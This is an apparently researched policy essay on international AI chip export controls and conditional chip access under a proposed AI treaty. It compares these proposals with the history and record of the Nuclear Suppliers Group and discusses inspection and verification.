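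Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, set out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is less restrictive for its members. They could keep training frontier models under safeguards set by a new International AI Agency. These safeguards might include risk assessments, protection of model weights and monitoring of large data centres. Suppliers would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states the agency had found compliant, and a state that lost access could regain it by complying again. Belfield takes this link between exports and inspection from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.

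Belfield envisages four phases:

1. Suppliers give each chip a unique identifier and record its transfers in a registry. Six companies could start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. They document who is responsible for each chip at every stage, and auditors make random checks.
3. They build security features into new chips, such as location checks or limits on connecting them in large clusters.
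4. They withhold the best chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

The refusal to sell comes last because suppliers can hardly make access conditional until they know where their chips go. The first three phases would also strengthen existing export controls, so governments could begin them without deciding whether they wanted a treaty. Belfield, who wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025, expects a coalition of American allies without China. He argues that this would still offer China more than the export controls of the time did, because China could regain access to chips by accepting safeguards. That offer has become somewhat less attractive since Washington agreed to let China buy H200 chips without safeguards on how its developers train their models.

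Belfield's agreement would cover few products. He and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that the best AI chips make up less than 1% of chips made on processes below 7 nanometres. A state outside the agreement could still buy phones and cars, so it would lose much less than under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines export controls on non-members with a larger reward for joining. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and prevent non-members from undercutting them. The export controls would cover chips and cloud computing, and could expand to the weights of dangerous models. In return for joining, poorer members could choose among subsidised access to AI models, computing capacity for running them, help in adapting them to local needs, and cash. O'Keefe warns that sharing chips or model weights could backfire if a state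 took them and then broke its commitments. The arrangement would also be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside. Even if its chips were worse than the best American ones, China could compete by offering technological aid with fewer conditions.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, would instead keep chips from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and they doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold. Sellers would need licences that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers, and inspectors would check that the chips remained at their recorded locations. Pariah states would have no way to earn access, so the policy would give them no incentive to join an agreement.

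Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest how the United States and China might cooperate before they agree on any limits for themselves. The United States helped to secure Russian nuclear material after the Soviet collapse because neither country wanted it to reach terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the United States treated AI chips with similar care, China might do the same. The argument is plausible for terrorists but less convincing for pariah states, since China might regard some of them as useful partners.

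Most of the detailed proposals for verifying an AI agreement do not include denying chips to states outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that three include export controls on AI chips, two include controls on chipmaking equipment, and one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, limits cloud access for non-party states. Seven include registries of chip locations. The three proposals with export controls come from a small group of people, since Aaron Scher co-wrote two of them and Koopmanschap co-wrote the other.

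The comparison probably understates interest in chip denial, because Koopmanschap and Barten left out papers that mainly discuss institutions, and the plans by Belfield, O'Keefe and Hendrycks and colleagues are not among the eight. Still, it suggests that researchers have worked more on verifying that parties comply than on dealing with states outside the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider transfer controls technically sound, but they deliberately set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are likely to decide whether a state joins.

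### Would access to chips persuade states to join?

The argument for making access conditional is simple. AI chips are valuable and only members can get them, so states will join. To see where it might fail, suppose that a government considers only its own interests. It would join if

$$A_{\text{in}} - C > A_{\text{out}} - P$$

where $A_{\text{in}}$ is the value of the computing it could use as a member and $C$ is the cost of its obligations, including any AI projects it would have to give up. $A_{\text{out}}$ is the value of the computing it could get without joining, and $P$ is the cost of any other penalties it would expect, such as sanctions. Access to chips encourages membership only to the extent that $A_{\text{in}}$ exceeds $A_{\text{out}}$. Even a large gap may be too small if the obligations are costly.

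The value of access depends on what members may do with the chips. Under Belfield's agreement, a member could train frontier models if it followed the safeguards. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member could run existing models and develop specialised applications, but it could not train anything above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Chip access under a halt is therefore least attractive to governments that want to build frontier AI, which are the governments a halt most needs as members. It is more attractive to governments that mainly want AI for their hospitals and businesses, but many of them have few data centres and no plans for large ones, so the right to import thousands of chips may not interest them much. O'Keefe's subsidised AI services might appeal to them more.

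Reserving access for members is also difficult. China could undercut an allied coalition by selling chips to non-members. A US–China coalition would close off that source, but its members would still have reasons to make exceptions for friendly states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined a similar problem when the Trump administration was replacing the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. It recommended keeping a system of tiers, giving better terms to India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to strike deals with undecided states. It also warned that excessive control would cut American firms off from large foreign markets. Each special arrangement would weaken a treaty, even though there may be good reasons to sell, because a country like India would have less reason to sign if it could already get chips as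 a valued partner.

Some evidence suggests that states will align with Washington to gain from AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. However, no existing agreement requires members to give up large training runs, so their decision is little evidence of what states would sacrifice for chips.

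### When a state would rather stay out

A government would be hardest to persuade to join if it thought advanced AI was essential to its defence. Like India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it might stay out and accept slower economic growth to have its own AI programme. Offering it more chips would not change its mind, because the treaty would forbid the use it cared about most. A security guarantee might persuade it to join, if it trusted whoever offered the guarantee.

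Other countries' restraint could also make staying out more attractive. If every other developer stopped, a company in the last state outside the agreement would have no competitors at the frontier. Belfield worries about such a "compute haven", which would attract AI developers with weak regulation, much as a tax haven attracts money. The attraction would grow as more states joined, but so would the coalition's ability to cut off the haven's chip supply. Under a US–China coalition, the threat of losing supply would probably outweigh the attraction for a state that had few chips of its own. Under an allied coalition, a haven supplied by China could do well.

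Middle powers may object to how a treaty is run even if they accept its purpose. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, without ratification by the other parties. France or India would accept rules that the United States and China could later change without them. Scher and colleagues expect major powers to join only if the agreement suits their interests, and leave the council's eventual membership open to negotiation. A seat on the council might do more than chips to persuade middle powers to join.

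Belfield foresees another kind of resentment, because a chip agreement could create a hierarchy like that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that might resent new conditions. Suppliers might be able to offer these two countries something short of unrestricted ownership. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States continue to develop secure data centres with both, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking it in computing power.

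### Does rented access weaken the incentive?

Renting chips to non-party states raises $A_{\text{out}}$ and so reduces the reward for joining. The effect could be large under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a non-party state could run existing models on chips rented in a member's data centre, which is most of what members could do with their own chips. Membership would still bring physical possession of the chips, unrestricted purchases of other advanced chips and some protection from sanctions. But a government that wanted only AI services might decide that renting was enough.

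Like a ban on sales, a ban on rentals gives the state more reason to make or smuggle chips. In a related recommendation for American policy, CNAS proposes that Washington support useful AI applications abroad to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute", meaning powerful computing under a country's own control. Rented access is also easy to withdraw, since a supplier can disconnect a customer within minutes.

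The better choice depends on whether the state has a realistic alternative source of chips. A small country with no chip industry and no willing supplier would have little choice but to join or go without, so a rental ban would add pressure at modest risk. China could respond by sending more business to Huawei, and the allies would lose rental income and the ability to see what Chinese customers were doing. For a state between these extremes, the parties could sell AI services through an API but refuse to rent out large clusters. This would meet most of the state's civilian needs without letting it train large models, and the state would still have to join to get its own chips.

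## How does the Nuclear Suppliers Group work, and what has it achieved?

Belfield took the nuclear trade as his model. Its suppliers have refused some customers for half a century. They coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China, follow common guidelines on nuclear exports.

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, which are cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. Both kinds of plant also serve civilian nuclear power, so a government can have a peaceful reason to buy one. A state with reactors but neither kind of plant can't make bomb material, so suppliers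 worry most about enrichment and reprocessing.

### How suppliers came to cooperate

In the 1950s suppliers competed for nuclear customers. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes how India got better technology on easier terms by telling the Americans about Soviet offers and the British about French interest. Under a deal completed in 1956, Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. The reactor came without safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check that a state does not use nuclear material for weapons. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British government archives, attributes this partly to the fact that the IAEA did not yet exist. An American firm also helped design India's reprocessing plant, and by 1964 India had plutonium.

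The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dealt with part of this problem. Article III.2 requires safeguards on nuclear material exported to states without nuclear weapons, and on equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, but the treaty did not define this equipment. According to a paper circulated by the United Nations (2005), 15 supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They produced a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. This group, the Zangger Committee, still exists, but its understandings have no status in international law, according to a statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Its first list was short, and France, a major exporter outside the NPT, would not accept rules tied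 to the treaty.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. That summer Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and his planning staff decided to form a new group of suppliers that did not depend on the NPT. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and the seven countries began meeting in London in 1975.

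The seven governments quickly agreed on a list of goods but not on how much of a buyer's nuclear programme inspectors should see. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, now usually called comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear activities, not just its imports. Stewart found that in September 1975 the British counted four of the seven in favour and expected two more to follow if France agreed. France refused, so the guidelines required safeguards only on the exports and what they produced. By the time 15 governments published the guidelines through the IAEA in February 1978, the group had stopped meeting.

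France, an American ally, opposed further meetings because it feared that developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them. The Soviet Union wanted to continue. The Carter administration, which cared most about stopping reprocessing, had turned to a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, its senior official for non-proliferation, later told Stewart that the study had put off the safeguards question indefinitely. The full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991.

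The Nuclear Suppliers Group revived mainly because of the discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret weapons programme. Iraq, a party to the NPT, had bought industrial goods that were not on any nuclear list and used them to make equipment that was listed. Suppliers had known about this gap since the 1970s. Once they had the political support to close it, a working group needed only four meetings over nine months to draw up controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Meanwhile, France had decided to join the NPT and dropped its objection to comprehensive safeguards. In Warsaw in April 1992, the members adopted both the dual-use controls and a requirement for comprehensive safeguards.

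### What happens when a buyer places an order

When a firm in a member state receives an order from abroad, the firm and its government first check whether the goods are on either of the group's two lists, which members usually update every year. The trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, enrichment plants and their main components. The dual-use list covers goods like machine tools and lasers, if they are good enough to contribute significantly to a weapons programme. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government block the export of an unlisted item that it believes is meant for such a programme.

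If the goods are on the trigger list, the buyer's government must formally promise not to use them for nuclear explosives, to protect them against theft, and to ask the supplier before passing the most sensitive items to another country. It must also have comprehensive safeguards, unless it is one of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states because they tested a bomb before 1967. The rule therefore treats India, Pakistan and Israel as states without nuclear weapons, although they have them.

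Suppliers may still refuse a buyer that meets all these conditions. Under a principle adopted in 1994, a supplier should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer has signed. Under the guidelines, suppliers should also exercise particular restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The exporter's own government decides whether to approve a sale, and the group does not vote on it. If a government refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the other members, who have agreed not to approve the same sale without consulting it first. Without this "no undercut" policy, a refusal might just send the buyer to a competitor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the policy is meant to let other members deny the request too. But members have only agreed to consult, so one that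 still disagrees with the refusal can approve the sale.

The NSG's guidelines are not legally binding, according to the group's own account of its work in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Members apply them through their national laws. The group decides by consensus, so any one of the 48 governments can block a new rule or a new member. It has no secretariat and no general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents, the United States runs the system for sharing information, and Germany hosts the website. The group has no penalty for members that break the guidelines. They face only complaints and whatever pressure other governments choose to apply.

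The NSG is separate from the NPT and the IAEA but depends on both. The NPT is a binding treaty under which the states that joined without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors check that these states comply, but the agency doesn't decide who may buy what. NSG members set the terms of sale and rely on IAEA inspections to check that buyers meet them.

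This makes the 1992 rule much harder on states outside the NPT than on its parties, which have to accept comprehensive safeguards anyway. According to the group's account in the IAEA circular, few NPT parties have been refused listed goods, and almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. In practice, the rule works as an embargo on a handful of non-party states. Each could lift it by opening its whole nuclear programme to inspectors, but those with nuclear weapons have never been willing to do so.

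### Two cancelled reprocessing plants

South Korea started looking for a nuclear option in 1969, when President Nixon told America's allies to do more for their own defence. It tried to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. American intelligence analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years.

Gheorghe describes how the United States stopped the purchase. France agreed to withdraw its offer if someone compensated it. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant, and the United States threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. Its scientists later ran enrichment experiments in a laboratory, but they could not make enough material there for a bomb, and President Chun Doo-hwan had ended the effort by 1981.

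France had also agreed to sell a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. It gave up that sale too under American pressure, and according to Stewart it told Pakistan in March 1977.

Gheorghe treats the South Korean case as evidence that a suppliers' cartel works, but the NSG probably deserves only part of the credit. Under its guidelines, members agreed only to show restraint in selling reprocessing plants. Individual governments stopped the sales through a series of bargains and threats. South Korea also relied on American troops and reactors, which gave Washington leverage that suppliers seldom have over a customer. The group's main contribution was probably to make it less likely that another member would fill the cancelled order.

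### Pakistan's centrifuges and the Khan network

Losing the French plant did not stop Pakistan, because it had already started work on enrichment. In 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gave the country centrifuge designs he had taken from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He returned home in 1975 to run the programme and bought parts from Urenco's European suppliers. By 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

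Khan's buyers mostly avoided items on the trigger list. They wanted inverters, for example, which control the frequency of an electric current. Lifts and many other machines contain inverters, but only some inverters run at frequencies high enough for a centrifuge. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy them, but did not decide to control their export until October 1978. A British trade official accepted the decision reluctantly, because he doubted it would work and worried about its effect on ordinary trade.

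Britain then had to persuade other countries one at a time. It approached five that it believed made suitable inverters and six that it thought might be able to. It left out a third group that could have made them if they wished, which included China, India, South Korea and the Soviet Union. Stewart thinks that if the NSG had kept meeting, it would probably have become a key forum for controlling such goods. But meetings might have helped less than he suggests. British officials were wary of discussing Pakistan with the Soviet Union, an NSG member, in case it exploited the issue.

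The larger failure came later, when Pakistan became a source of the same technology. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the machines from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Iran began its programme in the late 1980s with know-how from Khan's network, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*. The Washington Institute recounts that Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf alleged that Khan sent several centrifuges to North Korea in the late 1990s. Pakistani officials have blamed Khan and other individuals for these transfers, but experts cited by Gheorghe doubt that the government was uninvolved. Either way, Pakistan was outside the NSG and had never agreed to its rules.

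Gheorghe argues that these cases show how effective the group was, because Iran and North Korea could get sensitive technology only from a supplier outside it. That is fair, but it also means that failing to stop one country created a supplier for three others, and the group had no means of controlling that supplier.

### The exemption for India and China's sales to Pakistan

In September 2008 the NSG exempted India, whose nuclear test had led suppliers to found the group, from its rule on comprehensive safeguards. The United States and India had announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation in July 2005, but India had never joined the NPT and would not open its military facilities to inspectors. The exemption allowed nuclear exports to India for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. NSG members cited several steps that India had taken or promised to take, including separating its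 civilian facilities from its military ones, giving the IAEA extra inspection rights at the civilian sites, continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests, and following the NSG's guidelines in its own exports.

The exemption put more of India's programme under inspection and brought a potential supplier closer to the group's rules. But India also gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons. Until then, the group had refused that access to any state that began a weapons programme outside the treaty. Foreign fuel for India's power stations also left more of its own uranium available for bombs. Other governments could conclude that a large enough country can wait for the rules to change.

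Pakistan received no such exemption, yet China has sold it reactors. Gheorghe says these sales undermine the rule against supplying states outside the NPT. The guidelines published by the IAEA, however, apply the rule on comprehensive safeguards only to agreements made after a member adheres to them. Earlier agreements require safeguards only on the items supplied. China joined the NSG in 2004, so whether a particular sale broke the rule depends on whether an older agreement covered it. The group has no court to decide this, and because it works by consensus, China could block any joint finding against itself. Russia had already caused a similar dispute in 1994 by supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant.

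Neither India nor Pakistan has become a member. The United States and Russia have supported India's admission since the group began considering it in 2011, while China has opposed it and favoured Pakistan.

### Do supply controls stop states from getting the bomb?

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Jenkins points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear experts have argued since 1945 over whether to control technology or to change what governments want.

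Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology are no longer enough. He says nearly any state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could realistically control. A secret centrifuge programme is also very hard to detect. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

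On this account, export controls worked for a while and then became less effective. As early as 1954, the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015). The tools needed to make centrifuges were state of the art then, but by the 1980s ordinary industry had better ones. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the remaining difficulty is running a research programme well, which Libya and possibly Iraq failed to do. He notes that most of the countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. He takes this as a reason to address countries' motives for wanting one, by reducing the threats their governments face and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of status.

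Other researchers doubt that the states of most concern could have made centrifuges without help. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit procurement, says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability and relied on foreign suppliers. A similar dispute arose when Kemp and Joshua Pollack reported that North Korea seemed able to make key centrifuge parts, and that export controls and sanctions had probably reached the limit of their effectiveness. According to Space Daily's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report*, the Institute for Science and International Security replied that North Korea had recently imported restricted goods from China.

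A state that bought parts abroad may have needed to, or may have found it quicker than making them, and the purchases alone don't show which. Even if buying only saved time, blocking the purchases would have delayed the programme, and a delay can be enough to stop it if the government changes its mind or loses power in the meantime.

Later nuclear weapons projects succeeded less often than early ones, even though the technology had become easier. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, which updates data from the political scientist Jacques Hymans, finds that all of the early projects succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten later ones did. Supply controls might explain the change, but so might the badly run research programmes that Kemp describes.

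Gheorghe favours a supply-based explanation. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another and get sensitive technology with few conditions, as India did. Great powers want to prevent this, but can form a cartel only if their own rivalry is mild enough for them to cooperate. She therefore expects nuclear weapons to spread fastest when several great powers are intense rivals, and slowest when one power dominates.

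To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, using twenty archives and sources in eight languages. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990, after the superpowers had begun to cooperate. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was dominant, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975, and the few that went ahead came with strict safeguards.

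Gheorghe adds case studies of India, South Korea and Romania, though the Romanian case supports her argument less than she suggests. Romania's communist government wanted the ability to build a bomb at short notice. In 1978, the year the NSG published its guidelines, Romania bought shielded chambers for extracting plutonium from a French firm that offered a lower price and less intrusive inspections than its American competitor. Romanian scientists used them to extract some plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe attributes the end of the programme to the stronger controls of the 1990s, which cut off foreign supplies. But Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator behind the programme, had fallen in 1989, and the new government may not have wanted a bomb.

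Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, finds her argument persuasive but thinks there are simpler explanations for the overall trend. The NPT and the agreements around it grew stronger over the same decades. Suppliers also learned from India's test that it was dangerous to sell technology they had once promoted. Either development could have reduced sales and slowed the spread of weapons, regardless of relations between the great powers.

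Gheorghe calls the NSG a highly effective cartel from 1975, but Stewart's archival history shows that for most of the next sixteen years it held no meetings, had no controls on dual-use goods and did not require comprehensive safeguards. The two accounts are easier to reconcile because Gheorghe's data cover sales of whole facilities and leave out trade in parts. Suppliers seem to have stopped selling complete enrichment and reprocessing plants to most countries, which made the bomb harder to get for a state like South Korea that had planned to buy a plant. They did much worse at stopping states from assembling a plant out of industrial components, as Pakistan and Iraq showed.

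Kemp's evidence concerns this second route, so he and Gheorghe disagree less than their titles suggest. A state that can't buy a plant has to build one, which takes longer and requires competent management and a government that stays interested. Kemp thinks this obstacle is now small for most countries and will keep shrinking. Gheorghe expects the first route, buying a plant, to reopen because rivalry between the United States, China and Russia makes it harder for them to hold suppliers to common terms. She cites Saudi Arabia, which bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and has sought enrichment technology from competing sellers. Early regards this prediction as the real test of her theory. If Gheorghe is right, sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology should rise sharply by the 2030s.

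## Which parts of the nuclear model carry over to AI chips?

AI chips have far fewer suppliers than nuclear technology, which is one clear advantage for supply controls. Each dual-use item that the NSG controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a 2019 book on nuclear safeguards edited by James Doyle and cited by Belfield. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers.

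Whether these firms can replace one another matters as much as how many there are. Firms that make the same item can, so if six firms make an inverter fast enough for a centrifuge, all six must refuse to sell to keep a state from buying one. Firms at different steps of chipmaking can't replace one another, so a single refusal can be enough. A state that wants to print chips with EUV needs ASML, and ASML can stop it by refusing to sell, even if every other supplier is willing.

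A simple model shows how large the difference is. Suppose that each supplier refuses with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $n$ firms make the same item, the chance that all of them refuse is

$$P_{\text{replaceable}} = p^n$$

If a state instead needs $k$ different items and a single firm makes each one, the chance that at least one firm refuses is

$$P_{\text{indispensable}} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

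If each firm has a 95% chance ($p$) of refusing to supply the state, six replaceable firms all refuse 74% of the time, and 59 all refuse only 5% of the time. With two indispensable firms, a refusal by either one stops the state, which happens 99.75% of the time.

The model treats suppliers' decisions as independent, but one government's order binds every firm in its country, so replaceable firms are more likely to refuse together than the model suggests. Few chip suppliers are completely indispensable. For example, a fab without EUV lithography can use DUV and accept slower production.

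Nuclear trade also has some choke points. Viski and Stewart (2018), in *The Changing Architecture of Nuclear Trade*, define a choke-point good by comparing supply with demand, so an item can qualify even if several firms make it. Project Alpha's *Preventing the diversion of sensitive vacuum measuring equipment* (2014) gives the example of a pressure gauge made by MKS, without which some uranium enrichment could falter. Chip factories use the same gauges. MKS adopted a special delivery programme to keep them from reaching weapons programmes, which suggests that having few makers isn't enough to prevent diversion.

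Nvidia may be hard to replace as a manufacturer, but anyone who owns an H100 can resell it, and one H100 is as good as another. A state looking for a hundred of them needs only one willing seller among thousands of owners. The concentration of suppliers therefore makes it much easier to stop a state from making chips than from buying them.

### Chips compared with uranium and centrifuges

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They argue that the amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) instead compares a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This comparison is closer because chips, like centrifuges, can be reused to train one model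 after another, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium.

It also suggests a way to measure how dangerous a stock of chips is. Nuclear analysts use "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. For AI, the equivalent is the time a state would need to complete a forbidden training run:

$$T = \frac{C}{N \times r}$$

Here $C$ is the computation in the run, $N$ is the number of chips and $r$ is the useful speed of each. At the H100's useful speed of $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, 1,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 29 days, and 10,000 would reach it in three. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, allows groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to operate only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, so the rule leaves a wide margin of safety at today's speeds.

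The comparison is weakest on how much computing power is enough to be dangerous. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. Nobody knows how much computing power dangerous AI requires, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that governments may therefore have to monitor more and more computing hardware over time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) also updates its lists, but mostly to describe the same few routes to a bomb more precisely, whereas a chip coalition would have to keep extending its controls to weaker chips with more civilian users.

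The pace of change makes chip control harder. Sastry and colleagues conclude that chip controls may affect when a state gets a capability more than whether it does, and they recommend reviewing them at least once a year. The nuclear rules developed far more slowly. The NSG adopted its requirement for comprehensive safeguards 22 years after the NPT came into force.

Small shipments of AI chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because chips aren't radioactive and look like other electronics. Radioactivity helps customs officers find uranium and plutonium at ports and lets inspectors check what a sample contains.

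Large data centres are easier to find than small ones because they use more power. Belfield estimates that a cluster of 10,000 H100s would use about 10 megawatts. It may therefore be easier to spot than a centrifuge plant, which Kemp considers very hard to detect. At the same rate, a hundred H100s would use a tenth of a megawatt, less than a large supermarket. A government could also put AI chips in an ordinary data centre or on a military base, where outsiders would struggle to identify them.

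The volume of ordinary trade also makes chips harder to control. Gheorghe found only 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants in the whole nuclear age, so suppliers could consider each sale individually. Chip firms sell millions of AI chips a year, nearly all to customers who aren't trying to build anything dangerous. The chip trade is more like the trade in nuclear parts that also had ordinary uses, which included many of the centrifuge parts Pakistan bought. Suppliers controlled that part of the nuclear trade least well.

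AI chips are at least easy to distinguish from most other chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They warn that this distinction may not last, because a determined developer might eventually train large models by linking many gaming processors.

**Durability.** Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, but AI chips wear out and fall behind newer models within a few years. Belfield argues that this makes chips hard to stockpile, since a company that can't keep buying new ones will soon be unable to compete at the frontier. This makes it easier to keep a state behind its rivals, but helps much less with keeping its training below a fixed limit.

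The largest difference is that AI models can be copied, which makes them harder to control. Each nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, and knowing how to design one is often not enough to build it. But anyone who gets hold of a dangerous model's weights can copy and run it, even if they have too few chips to train it. Chip suppliers can't solve this problem by themselves, so the coalition would also have to protect the weights of its own models and prevent its developers from releasing dangerous ones.

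*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy make several of these points and add that private companies lead AI development, while governments led early nuclear work. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The policy of selling only to buyers who accept inspection deserves this scrutiny because it depends on an institution that chip suppliers don't have.

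### The missing inspectors

When the NSG began to require comprehensive safeguards in 1992, the IAEA had already been inspecting nuclear sites for decades, so the NSG didn't need its own inspectors.

No international agency inspects AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that American export controls assume that someone can verify how a buyer uses its chips after the sale, but don't provide a way to do it. American officials visit some buyers, mainly to check that the chips are still there. An agency enforcing a treaty would also need to know what the chips were computing, which is more like checking how far a plant has enriched its uranium than counting its centrifuges.

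A chip supplier might ask for conditions like the earliest ones on nuclear exports. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Zangger Committee set three, on peaceful use, safeguards and re-export. Chip buyers could already make equivalent promises about AI training and resale, but safeguards would first require trained inspectors and agreement on what they may see.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system that governments could set up sooner, modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. National agencies would decide whether to license each sale based on the type of chip, the buyer, the intended use and the number requested, and they could set a quota for each buyer. This could stop a suspicious purchase, but suppliers would learn little about what happened to chips they had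 already sold.

### Supplying on condition of inspection

Under an "inspect, then supply" rule, a government that wanted chips would first declare every AI chip and large data centre in its territory. Inspectors would check the declaration and agree with the government on how to monitor the sites. Suppliers would then ship a first batch, and would send the next only after the inspectors had confirmed that the earlier chips were still in place and not being used for forbidden training. If the government obstructed the inspectors, shipments would stop until it let them back in.

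The inspectors would need access to all of the state's AI chips, not just the imported ones. Suppose a state already had 2,000 H100s and bought 5,000 more. If inspectors watched only the new chips, the government could move its hospitals' and companies' work onto them and use the old ones for a forbidden run of about two weeks. NSG members argued over the same question for nuclear goods and eventually chose comprehensive safeguards.

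Selling chips in batches limits how many a state can keep if it expels the inspectors. This works well if the danger comes from very large clusters, but badly if the limit is as low as $10^{24}$ FLOP, because even a first batch of 1,000 chips could exceed that in a month. The coalition would then have to be able to disable the chips it had sold, or else keep its chips abroad and rent out access to them.

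*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more ambitious version, in which the chips would provide evidence that a buyer outside the agreement was obeying its terms. Suppliers could then sell to a non-party state without sending inspectors to every site. But the hardware isn't ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and four more years to get them into enough chips. By then, the supplier states might have less control over chipmaking.

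A plain ban is much simpler, because suppliers can impose it immediately and nobody has to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing. But a government under a ban gets the same treatment whether it builds dangerous AI or not, so the ban gives it no reason to hold back. A ban also gives suppliers no information about chips the state has smuggled in or made itself.

Conditional supply does better on both points, as long as the inspections work. If they don't, suppliers are exchanging chips for a promise they can't verify. A ban is therefore safer until the coalition has inspectors it trusts, and it remains the only option against a government that refuses inspection.

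A state could be allowed to receive chips without joining the treaty. Some governments might object to how the draft treaty is run but have no wish to train large models. If they opened their data centres to inspection, the treaty's technical body could make an exception to its presumption of denial. The coalition would get most of what it wanted from their membership, though members might then ask why they had signed.

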